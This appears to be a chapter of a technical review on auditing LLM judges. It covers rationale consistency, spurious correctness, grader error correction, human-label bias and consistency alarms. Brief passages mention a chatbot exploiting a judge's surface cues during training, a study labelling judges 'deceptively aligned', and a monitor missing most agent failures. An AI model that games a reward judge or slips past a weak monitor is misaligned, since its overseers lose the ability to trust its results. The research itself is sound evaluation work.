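$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

where |*R*ₕ| is the number of human reasons. In one example, the experts had three complaints about a piece of fan fiction, including a confusing dragon that shared its name with a human character. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the dragon without explaining the problem and missed the other two points. Its score was 0.25 / 3, or about 8%, although its verdict was right.

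The main dataset, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, with 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of these lists of reasons by hand and found them faithful to the original comments. A second dataset, CW-Atomic, has 207 creative writing pairs on which three annotators agreed.

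Some details of the procedure lower a judge's score in ways unrelated to its judgment. GPT-5 is instructed to keep only problems and errors, so a judge that explains its choice by the winner's strengths gets no credit, even if the experts did the same. Because a judge can give only five reasons, it can score at most 5/7 on the longest lists of human reasons. The score can also be too generous, because the formula measures only how many human reasons the judge found. A judge that gives three good reasons and two false ones scores the same as one that gives three good reasons and two harmless ones.

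### Right verdicts with different reasons

A user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four points, scoring 75%, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini listed B's emoji and clear labels as strengths, along with B's statement that its adverts were under 100 characters, but did not check whether either response kept to the limit.

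The same pattern held across the dataset. Among the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy (they chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often), but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy, but its Rationale Consistency was much lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its trainers' goals. The experiment gives no evidence of pretence, because a weaker model that relies on surface cues would produce the same results.

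Even the strongest models stayed under 40%. The ranking of models seems fairly robust. It barely changed when a different model did the matching, and its rank correlation with the ranking on creative writing was 0.85. But the 40% figure is hard to interpret, because the list for each pair combines several experts' comments and includes faults in the winning answer, such as B's missing message, which count against the verdict. A judge could score only 25% even if it found the one fault that decided the comparison.

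### Spurious correctness

*R-Align*, published in the same month, focuses on the reasons that settled the comparison, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call "key discriminators". In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The sympathetic answer is better, but a judge might choose it because it has bullet points. They call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness".

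Their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, extracts the key discriminators from a reference rationale and checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly identifies them. It then gives a single pass or fail. Let *c* be 1 if the judge's verdict on an item is right, and *v* be 1 if its rationale passes. The three metrics are

$$\text{L-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i, \qquad \text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-v_i)}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i v_i$$

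Label accuracy (L-Acc) is the share of items on which the verdict is right. Spurious correctness (S-Corr) is the share of those right verdicts that have the wrong reasons. The fidelity score (F-Score) is the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right, so F-Score = L-Acc × (1 − S-Corr). The table shows some results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
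|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Label accuracy varies by less than six points in this table, but spurious correctness ranges from 6% to 59%. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, gave the wrong reasons for more than half of its right verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's figure deserves little weight because it also wrote the reference rationales and graded every judge against them.

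GPT-5 did far better on *R-Align* than on MetaJudge, although both tests use HelpSteer3. MetaJudge measures how many of the experts' points the judge found, while *R-Align* covers only correct verdicts and tests whether the judge found the decisive points. A strong judge usually finds the main point but misses many of the lesser ones, so a Rationale Consistency of 40% doesn't mean that a judge has the wrong reasons 60% of the time.

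Only the HelpSteer3 results compare the judge's reasons with human reasons. Lai and colleagues also used RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, which contain human preferences without explanations. For these datasets, they showed Gemini 3 Pro which answer people had preferred and had it write a justification. If the judge agrees with that justification, the two models explain the human choice in the same way, but the people who made the choice may have had different reasons.

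### Training judges on reasons

Developers usually train judges by rewarding verdicts that match human preferences. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often earn the reward by guessing or by following a surface cue. Both papers therefore test rewarding the reasons as well.

Wang and colleagues multiply two numbers, one for the verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and one for the reasons. The second is average precision, which gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list:

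$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P_k \, \mathbb{I}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

Here *P*ₖ is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match a human one. Suppose humans give four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The judge's average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29.

The table shows the effect on Rationale Consistency.

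| Training | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. This fault almost disappeared with the combined reward, which is partly to be expected because that reward was based on lists of faults. The improvement carried over poorly to creative writing, where the judge trained with the combined reward scored only 0.01 above its starting point, though well above the judge trained on verdicts alone.

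Training on reasons also improved the verdicts. The larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. But when the verdict was dropped from the reward, the judge learned to list the right reasons and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding rationale agreement alone can therefore damage faithfulness alignment.

*R-Align* uses a stricter reward, which is 1 if both the verdict and the reasons are right and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for its 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3. The last column gives the average score on eight benchmarks of a smaller chatbot model that Lai and colleagues trained with each judge's verdicts as the reward. Before this training, the chatbot model scored 53.9.

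| Training of the judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

### Effects on the models that judges train

A judge's reasons matter for training because a model that learns from the judge can exploit the surface cues it relies on. *R-Align* compares two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that had nearly the same label accuracy on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same chatbot model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

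Chatbots were also better when their judges had been trained on reasons. The chatbot trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge did better on six of the eight benchmarks than the one trained with a verdict-only judge, with the largest gains in general conversation. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 69.1% in creative writing on Arena Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for the other chatbot. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, it scored only two points higher, which is within the margin of error.

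Lai and colleagues make the stronger claim that a judge's fidelity score predicts how well it will train other models, while its label accuracy does not. On HelpSteer3, the correlations with the chatbot's final average were 0.95 for fidelity and 0.37 for label accuracy. These figures appear to cover seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast. Recalculating from the published scores without it gives about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. Verdict-only training also fits the claim poorly, since it lowered the larger judge's fidelity score by four points without making the resulting chatbot worse.

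An outside test was less favourable to MetaJudge's training method. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges in several ways and tested them on seven benchmarks. MetaJudge's method averaged 65.9% with one judge and 66.6% with the other, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% for ordinary verdict-only training. It also showed no advantage when the judges were used to train chatbots. But the comparison was uneven, because MetaJudge's method needs human explanations and could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them, while verdict-only training used all 60,000. Li, Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

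That rival method tries to overcome the shortage of human explanations. It trains a helper model on the 12,000 explained pairs to write a checklist of points a good critique should cover, then uses that model to write checklists for the other 48,000. This raised the averages to 69.2% and 70.3%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has a similar aim, but its helper model predicts only a single score for the judge's critique. In the same test, it did about as well as verdict-only training. Human reasons therefore seem useful for training judges, but the benefit depends on how much of their detail the training keeps and how many pairs it covers.

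### When experts review the judge's reasons

Another way to measure rationale agreement is to show experts the judge's reasons and ask whether they accept them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for school science materials in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same title as the earlier study of trivia answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 teaching units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria and gave a rationale for each score. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and, separately, with each rationale.

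| Judge | Experts accepted the score | Experts accepted the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Average | 69.6% | 86.1% |

The experts accepted the reasoning more often than the scores, but Claude accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference. Claude scored much more strictly than the other two, averaging 2.18 compared with 2.81 for GPT-4o and 2.96 for Gemini. The experts apparently thought that Claude had identified real weaknesses but deducted too much for them. An audit of scores alone would have ruled Claude out as a judge, although its feedback might have been nearly as useful to a curriculum designer as GPT-4o's.

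All 12 units came from programmes already recognised for their quality, so a judge that gave everything a 3 would probably have done well on scores. Accepting a reason is also much easier than coming up with it. The experts didn't write down their own reasons first, and a fluent rationale may have persuaded them of points they would never have raised. The 86% therefore doesn't conflict with MetaJudge's 40%, because people can find most of a judge's reasons acceptable even if the judge misses most of theirs.

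### Are human reasons a good standard?

People don't always know why they preferred something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 online participants chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

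If human explanations can be after-the-fact justifications, a judge that matches them may not have reached its verdict the way people do. Wang and colleagues write about aligning a judge's "reasoning process" with human judgment, which overstates what a comparison of two written lists can show. The objection is weaker against the listed reasons themselves. If an advert leaves out the product's name, that is a fact about the advert, and it remains a good reason to criticise it even if the expert first disliked the advert for its hashtags. Wu's participants were also comparing unfamiliar texts in which they had little stake, and experts who write detailed comments may be harder to fool.

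Human reasons can be wrong. The user who wanted adverts for Tips wrote only "count limit 100". The experts took this to mean 100 characters, but if the user meant 100 words, response A was within the limit and one of the experts' four reasons is wrong. MetaJudge would still give a judge a lower score for leaving that reason out.

A judge can also have a good reason that no rater wrote down. *PRIMEAPE* lists this among its limitations. Lai and colleagues acknowledge it too, but argue that it matters little in practice because the strongest models rarely fail their test. If many different reasons were equally valid, they say, good judges would often differ from the reference.

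The reply is partly circular, because a model wrote the references and strong models may explain things alike. The results are consistent with this. GPT-5's spurious correctness was 11.7% on HelpSteer3, where the references summarise human comments, but 3.4% and 6.9% on the two datasets where Gemini 3 Pro came up with the reasons itself. Other strong judges show the same pattern. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Even so, agreement between models is not enough to show that there was one right reason.

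### Same score, different reasons

Research on simpler tasks shows that people can reach the same answer for different reasons. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of items, annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations. *LiTEx* (2025) treats such differences as a sign that several valid lines of reasoning exist. According to *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), people who reason in the same way are likely to choose the same label, but the reverse is less likely. These findings support checking a judge's reasons separately from its scores, but they also mean that no judge can match everyone's reasons.

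The reverse happens too. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), one annotator judged the same claim against a text and against an image, and gave different labels. Both explanations depended on whether the scene could be placed in Colorado. The experts in the school science study had a similar disagreement about a lesson in which children build balancing sculptures. One gave it a 3 because the children test and revise their own ideas, while the other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts them to think about forces. Both descriptions can be true, and the experts differed over which matters more. A judge that agreed with either expert would miss the other's main reason.

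LLM judges may give more uniform reasons than people do. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared two cybersecurity experts with two LLM judges on 71 short technical explanations. The judges' justifications were closer in meaning than the experts', which varied even when the experts gave the same rating. The study is small and exploratory, but it suggests that comparing a judge's reasons with another judge's would overstate how well they match human reasons.

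### What would a person score?

Wang and colleagues compare only models, so their results don't show how a model's Rationale Consistency compares with a typical expert's. A score of 40% would be poor if a typical expert scored 80% on the same test, but excellent if a typical expert scored 45%.

HelpSteer3 could provide the answer, because it has comments from several experts on each pair. An auditor would:

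1. Set aside one expert's comments and build the list of human reasons from the others'.
2. Score that expert's reasons against the list.
3. Score the judge's reasons against the same list, allowing both the same number of reasons.
4. Repeat with each expert in turn and average the results.

The auditor has to compare the judge and the expert against the same list of comments, since a list that combines more people's comments is longer and harder to cover. The auditor should also keep the praise in the original lists, or both scores will depend on who writes more complaints.

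Whatever the baseline, the auditor still has to examine the reasons that don't match. If the judge gives a reason the experts left out, the experts can say whether it is true and whether it matters, as they did with the science materials. If the judge misses a reason the experts gave, the auditor can check whether that reason was decisive. A judge that misses a stray hashtag but catches a missing product name needs much less correction than one that does the opposite, even though each has missed one reason.

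## Running the checks together: graders, sample sizes and decisions

Someone has to read the judge's rationales and decide whether they follow the criteria and support the scores. With thousands of rationales, an auditor will usually give this job to another language model. That rationale grader also makes mistakes, and if it is too lenient, the judge will look better than it is.

### How well models grade reasoning

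An auditor can test a grader by planting a mistake and checking whether the grader finds it. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. Three models then judged that step, given the steps before it. In a second test, the models read the whole solution and had to locate the bad step.

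| Grader | Bad steps caught | Good steps wrongly flagged | Perfect solutions wrongly flagged | Bad step located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it also rejected almost three in ten good ones. All three models raised many more false alarms on whole solutions than on individual steps.

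Checking one claim at a time can produce a high error rate per rationale even when the error rate per claim is low. The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini checked each one separately, and its false alarms were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of perfect solutions. An auditor therefore has to measure the grader on the same unit that the audit reports.

The graders were also poor at noticing omissions. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the graders still gave the solutions an average of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference scores averaged 2.2, but GPT-4.1 produced them, so the exact gap is uncertain. These models are no longer current, and a maths solution differs from a judge's rationale.

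The question the grader is asked also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of why a rule system had denied a request. In one case, the rules barred a family from public housing because its assets were too high and, separately, because it owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason is true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

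The rules made it possible to compute exactly which explanations were useful, meaning that changing the facts they cite could reverse the decision. Three model graders each rated 2,800 explanations. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62 for usefulness. AUROC is the chance that a grader rates a random useful explanation above a random useless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

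This result is less damning than it sounds, because correctness and usefulness differ and most of the explanations did cite a true reason. But the same ratings also failed to pick out the explanations that didn't cite one (0.54 to 0.56), and that is a real failure. On whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. Nobody could have known which of the three to trust without the exact answers.

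This suggests asking graders who audit a judge for an answer that can be checked, such as which score the rationale supports, as in the blind test.

A model that gives the same verdict every time may still give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 AI-written HR texts against lists of yes-or-no requirements, 90 times each, with randomness set to zero. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala grouped the 90 justifications for each verdict by meaning and measured the share in the largest group. That share was above 90% when the model had to find particular items in the text, such as named skills, but only 19% and 30% for two word limits, because the models kept reporting different word counts for the same text, at most one of which can be right.

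For subjective requirements, the share ranged from 35% to 83%, which is weaker evidence of a fault. If a text has several energetic verbs, any of them can be a good reason to call it action-oriented, so a model that quotes a different verb each time hasn't contradicted itself. The study also didn't test whether the verdicts were right. Still, Shergadwala's advice to check countable rules with ordinary code is sound. Auditors should also collect rationales from several runs for some items, since the saved rationale may not be typical.

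### Correcting for the grader's errors

If an auditor knows how often the grader errs, a formula can correct the pass rate. Let sensitivity (*Se*) be the share of good rationales the grader passes, and specificity (*Sp*) the share of bad rationales it fails. If a share θ of all rationales are good, the grader's pass rate *p* is

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts good rationales that pass, and the second counts bad ones that slip through. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

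$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.30 passes 92% of a judge's rationales. The true rate is (0.92 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.28, or about 79%. The correction is large because this grader would pass 70% of the rationales even if all were bad.

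The corrected figure is also much less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2 \frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2 \frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of rationales in the audit, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good rationales used to measure the grader. With *n* = 300 and *m*₀ = *m*₁ = 100, the 79% estimate has a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The uncorrected 92% would have had a margin of only three points, but it would have been wrong. Auditing an unlimited number of rationales would only reduce the 15-point margin to 10. To reduce it further, the auditor needs a better grader or more rationales already known to be good or bad.

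Those examples are slow to collect. If a fifth of a judge's rationales are bad, people have to read about 500 to find 100 bad ones. Planting mistakes is quicker, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind narrows the interval most.

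The correction matters most when the observed rate is close to the grader's false alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those error rates lowers an observed match rate of 6% to about 3% but leaves a rate of 20% unchanged.

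The formula assumes that the grader's error rates hold for the rationales in the audit, so an auditor shouldn't measure them on one judge's rationales and apply them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem with models that graded other models' answers. The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the grader, it was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using the same error rates for different models' answers led to the wrong winner, with high confidence, in one comparison.

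*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Such a judge can report almost no problems while many occur, particularly if it always misses some patterns. Its sensitivity also can't go directly into the formula, because the researchers measured it per pattern and the judge reports problems per conversation turn.

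### Why human graders should go first

Human graders can settle doubtful cases, but only if they judge each one before seeing the LLM's verdict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. People who saw the wrong advice before deciding were less accurate than those who decided first.

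This effect makes the judge look better in an audit. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label conversation excerpts by theme. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted many of them, and the model then scored significantly higher against their labels than against labels made without suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

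*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that independent graders find it hard to reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to one number. It recommends that experts first identify the information that matters. In an audit, raters can write down their main reason before they choose a score. These reasons can also be used to measure rationale agreement.

The auditor should then give the judge's rationales to people who haven't scored the texts. Someone who has scored a text may remember it, which would compromise a blind test of whether the rationale reveals the score.

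### A full audit with invented numbers

Suppose a school uses an LLM judge to score pupils' arguments for sufficiency from 1 to 3. The judge writes its reasons and then its score, and pupils see both. The auditor draws 300 arguments at random from recent work. Two teachers score each one and write down their main reason before seeing the judge's output. The auditor decides in advance that at least 90% of the judge's rationales must apply the sufficiency criterion.

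| Check | Items | Result | 95% interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score when the judge runs twice | 300 | 94% | 91–96% | – |
| Same score as the first teacher | 300 | 74% | 69–79% | Second teacher: 77% |
| Rationale applies the criterion (corrected) | 300 | 78% | 71–86% | Minimum: 90% |
| Score falls when premises become less believable | 100 | 31% | 23–41% | Plain repeat: 3% |
| Reader infers the score from the rationale | 150 | 86% | 80–91% | Teachers' rationales: 90% |
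| Score rises when the tone becomes more confident | 100 | 7% | 3–14% | Plain repeat: 3% |
| Rationale gives the first teacher's main reason | 180 | 61% | 54–68% | Second teacher: 66% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts, except for the corrected figure, which uses the variance formula above.

1. **Surface alignment.** The judge matches the first teacher on 74% of arguments, with a weighted kappa of 0.71. The second teacher does only slightly better, so the judge passes.

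2. **Instructional alignment.** The first model grader passes 92% of the rationales. Its error rates are those in the example above, so the corrected rate is 79%, with an interval from 64% to 94%. That is too wide to decide whether the judge meets the minimum. The auditor therefore rewrites the grader's question. The grader must now quote the sentence that says whether the premises, if true, would be enough, or answer "none". On new examples, its sensitivity is 0.94 and its specificity 0.85. It passes 77% of the rationales, which corrects to (0.77 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.85 − 1), or 78%, with a margin of eight points. The estimate has hardly moved, but the judge now clearly fails.

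Most of the failing rationales discuss whether the premises are true, which concerns acceptability. To test whether this affects the scores, the auditor takes 100 arguments that scored 2 or 3 and makes their premises less believable but no less sufficient. The score falls for 31 of them, so the judge's scores also mix the two criteria.

3. **Faithfulness alignment.** Readers who can't see the scores infer 86% of them correctly from the rationales. Mismatched rationales would give 40%, but even the teachers' own rationales reveal only 90% of their scores. The judge passes.

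4. **Causal faithfulness.** The auditor rewrites 100 arguments in a more confident tone. The score rises in 7 of them, compared with 3 in 100 when nothing changes, and no rationale mentions tone. This could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the auditor would need about 460 arguments in each condition. The test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

5. **Rationale agreement.** On 180 arguments that the judge and both teachers scored alike, the judge gives the first teacher's main reason 61% of the time and the second teacher does so 66% of the time. The judge finds the main problem nearly as often as a colleague would.

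The school can keep using the judge to track class averages, but it shouldn't show pupils the rationales yet. The auditor adds an instruction to assume that the premises are true, along with an example of an argument whose premises are doubtful but would be sufficient if true. Because a new prompt can change both scores and reasons, the auditor then repeats the first three checks on new arguments. Reusing the old arguments would make the fix look better than it is, because the auditor wrote it to correct errors found on them.

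### What each pattern of results means

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | No fault on this kind of text or with these cues | Use the judge for the tested purpose and watch for changes |
| Only surface alignment fails | The judge applies the criterion with a different standard, or the human scores are unreliable | Check how well the humans agree, then add scored examples or adjust the scale |
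| Only instructional alignment fails | The judge measures a neighbouring quality that usually goes along with the right one | Clarify the definition and test texts in which the two qualities differ |
| Only faithfulness alignment fails | The scores may be usable, but the reasons don't explain them | Check the scale and the order of output, or calculate the score from partial decisions |
| Only the cue test fails | Something the rationale leaves out affects the score | Remove the cue if possible, or average over versions with and without it |
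| Only rationale agreement is low | The judge sees other problems than people do | Have experts review the reasons that don't match |
| Surface and instructional alignment fail | The judge measures the wrong thing | Rewrite the prompt or replace the judge |
| Surface and faithfulness alignment fail | Good reasons turn into bad scores | Look for a reversed scale or an error in the software that extracts the score |

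These are first guesses, because one fault can cause several failures and two faults can hide each other. A judge that is too strict but also rewards length may match human scores well on long texts. The size of a failure matters more than the pass/fail label. If the minimum is 90% and 88% of rationales follow the criteria, the auditor has much less reason to change anything than if 50% do.

### A judge built for auditing

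Developers can also design a judge so that these checks are easier. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe a system called RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about evidence. The system then locks the checklist and stores a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited it. Every text gets the same checklist.
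2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence. Where possible, software checks that the evidence really is in the text.
3. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts these results into a final score.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on four datasets, using four language models as judges. RULERS had the highest weighted kappa in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions involved summaries scored by Llama models. On student essays scored by GPT-4o, RULERS reached 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the next best method.

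Part of the advantage comes from the human scores, which the other methods didn't get. When the researchers gave the same calibration to a plain prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for one score, its kappa on the essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54. RULERS still did much better, with 0.71. On summaries, the kappas were 0.37 and 0.40, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

The locked checklist makes instructional alignment easier to audit because each decision concerns one narrow question. But the model that writes the checklist can misread the rubric, and locking then preserves the mistake. The evidence check catches invented quotations but doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the decision.

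Faithfulness alignment is harder to assess. The final score always comes from the judge's structured output. But the statistical model uses squares and products of the partial scores and then adjusts the result to match the distribution of human scores, so a pupil couldn't work out the score from the checklist. A judge could also form a general impression first and fill in the checklist to match, so RULERS still needs the causal tests.

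### When to repeat an audit

An audit applies only to the judge model and prompt it tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) found little support for the common assumption that a newer or larger model will be at least as good a judge. The study tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of the six steps to the next size or release, only the one from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest gave a reliable gain, and only on two of the datasets.

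This doesn't prove that those releases were equivalent, since a test can easily miss a small gain. Two judges with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes, so replacing one with the other may change individual scores even when the average stays the same. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed.

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely improved accuracy. On one dataset, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The extra votes added little because the model made almost the same errors in every run.

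Auditors should repeat the full audit after any change to the judge model, its prompt, its rubric or its scoring scale. New kinds of text also require a new sample, because good results on school essays are weak evidence that the judge will do well on legal arguments. If only the rationale grader changes, the auditor can measure the new grader's errors and regrade the stored rationales. After a change to the software that reads the judge's output, the auditor should at least count how often it fails to read a verdict. In one experiment from the July study, the software recorded a win for answer A whenever it couldn't read the judge's first verdict.

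Some changes happen without notice, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. An auditor can catch many of these by running the judge every week on a fixed set of about 100 items. If 6% of scores normally change between runs and 20% change this week, the judge has probably changed. The fixed set can't reveal a change in the texts that users submit, so the auditor should also have people score a few new items occasionally.

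### Alarms that need no human labels

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to detect warning signs without human scores. Suppose one judge passes 90 of 100 texts and another passes 40 of the same 100 texts. They must disagree on at least 50, and one of them is wrong each time. At least one judge has therefore made 25 or more errors, so they can't both be more than 75% accurate, whatever the right answers are.

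Corrada-Emmanuel's method extends this to more labels. For every possible split of the correct answers among the labels, it checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they couldn't under any split, it raises an alarm. There are no false alarms as long as the items have right answers. But the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it can't detect an error that all the judges share.

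The paper's example appears to be wrong, although the logic is sound. Two graders compared 25 pairs of answers. One chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The paper concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on every label. But suppose the right answers were 6 for A, 15 for B and 4 ties. The first grader could then be right on 5 of the 6 As, 10 of the 15 Bs and all 4 ties, and the second on 4 of the As, all 15 Bs and 3 of the ties, so both would be right more than half the time on every label. These answers also fit the paper's counts of how the two graders' choices overlapped. Anyone who uses such an alarm should test the software on cases with a known answer.

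An auditor can also check whether a single judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. For each question, one measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict depends on the order:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{I}\left[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *y* is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer it sees, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 for a tie. Another measure counts how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which is impossible when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent too, with an IPI of 0.33 on complex tasks.

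Across 13 models, the consistency measures correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with performance on human-labeled benchmarks. The measures are useful for a first selection of judges, but the models varied widely in ability, and stronger models tend to do better on most tests. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pick the same answer in either order and rank any set of answers without contradiction.
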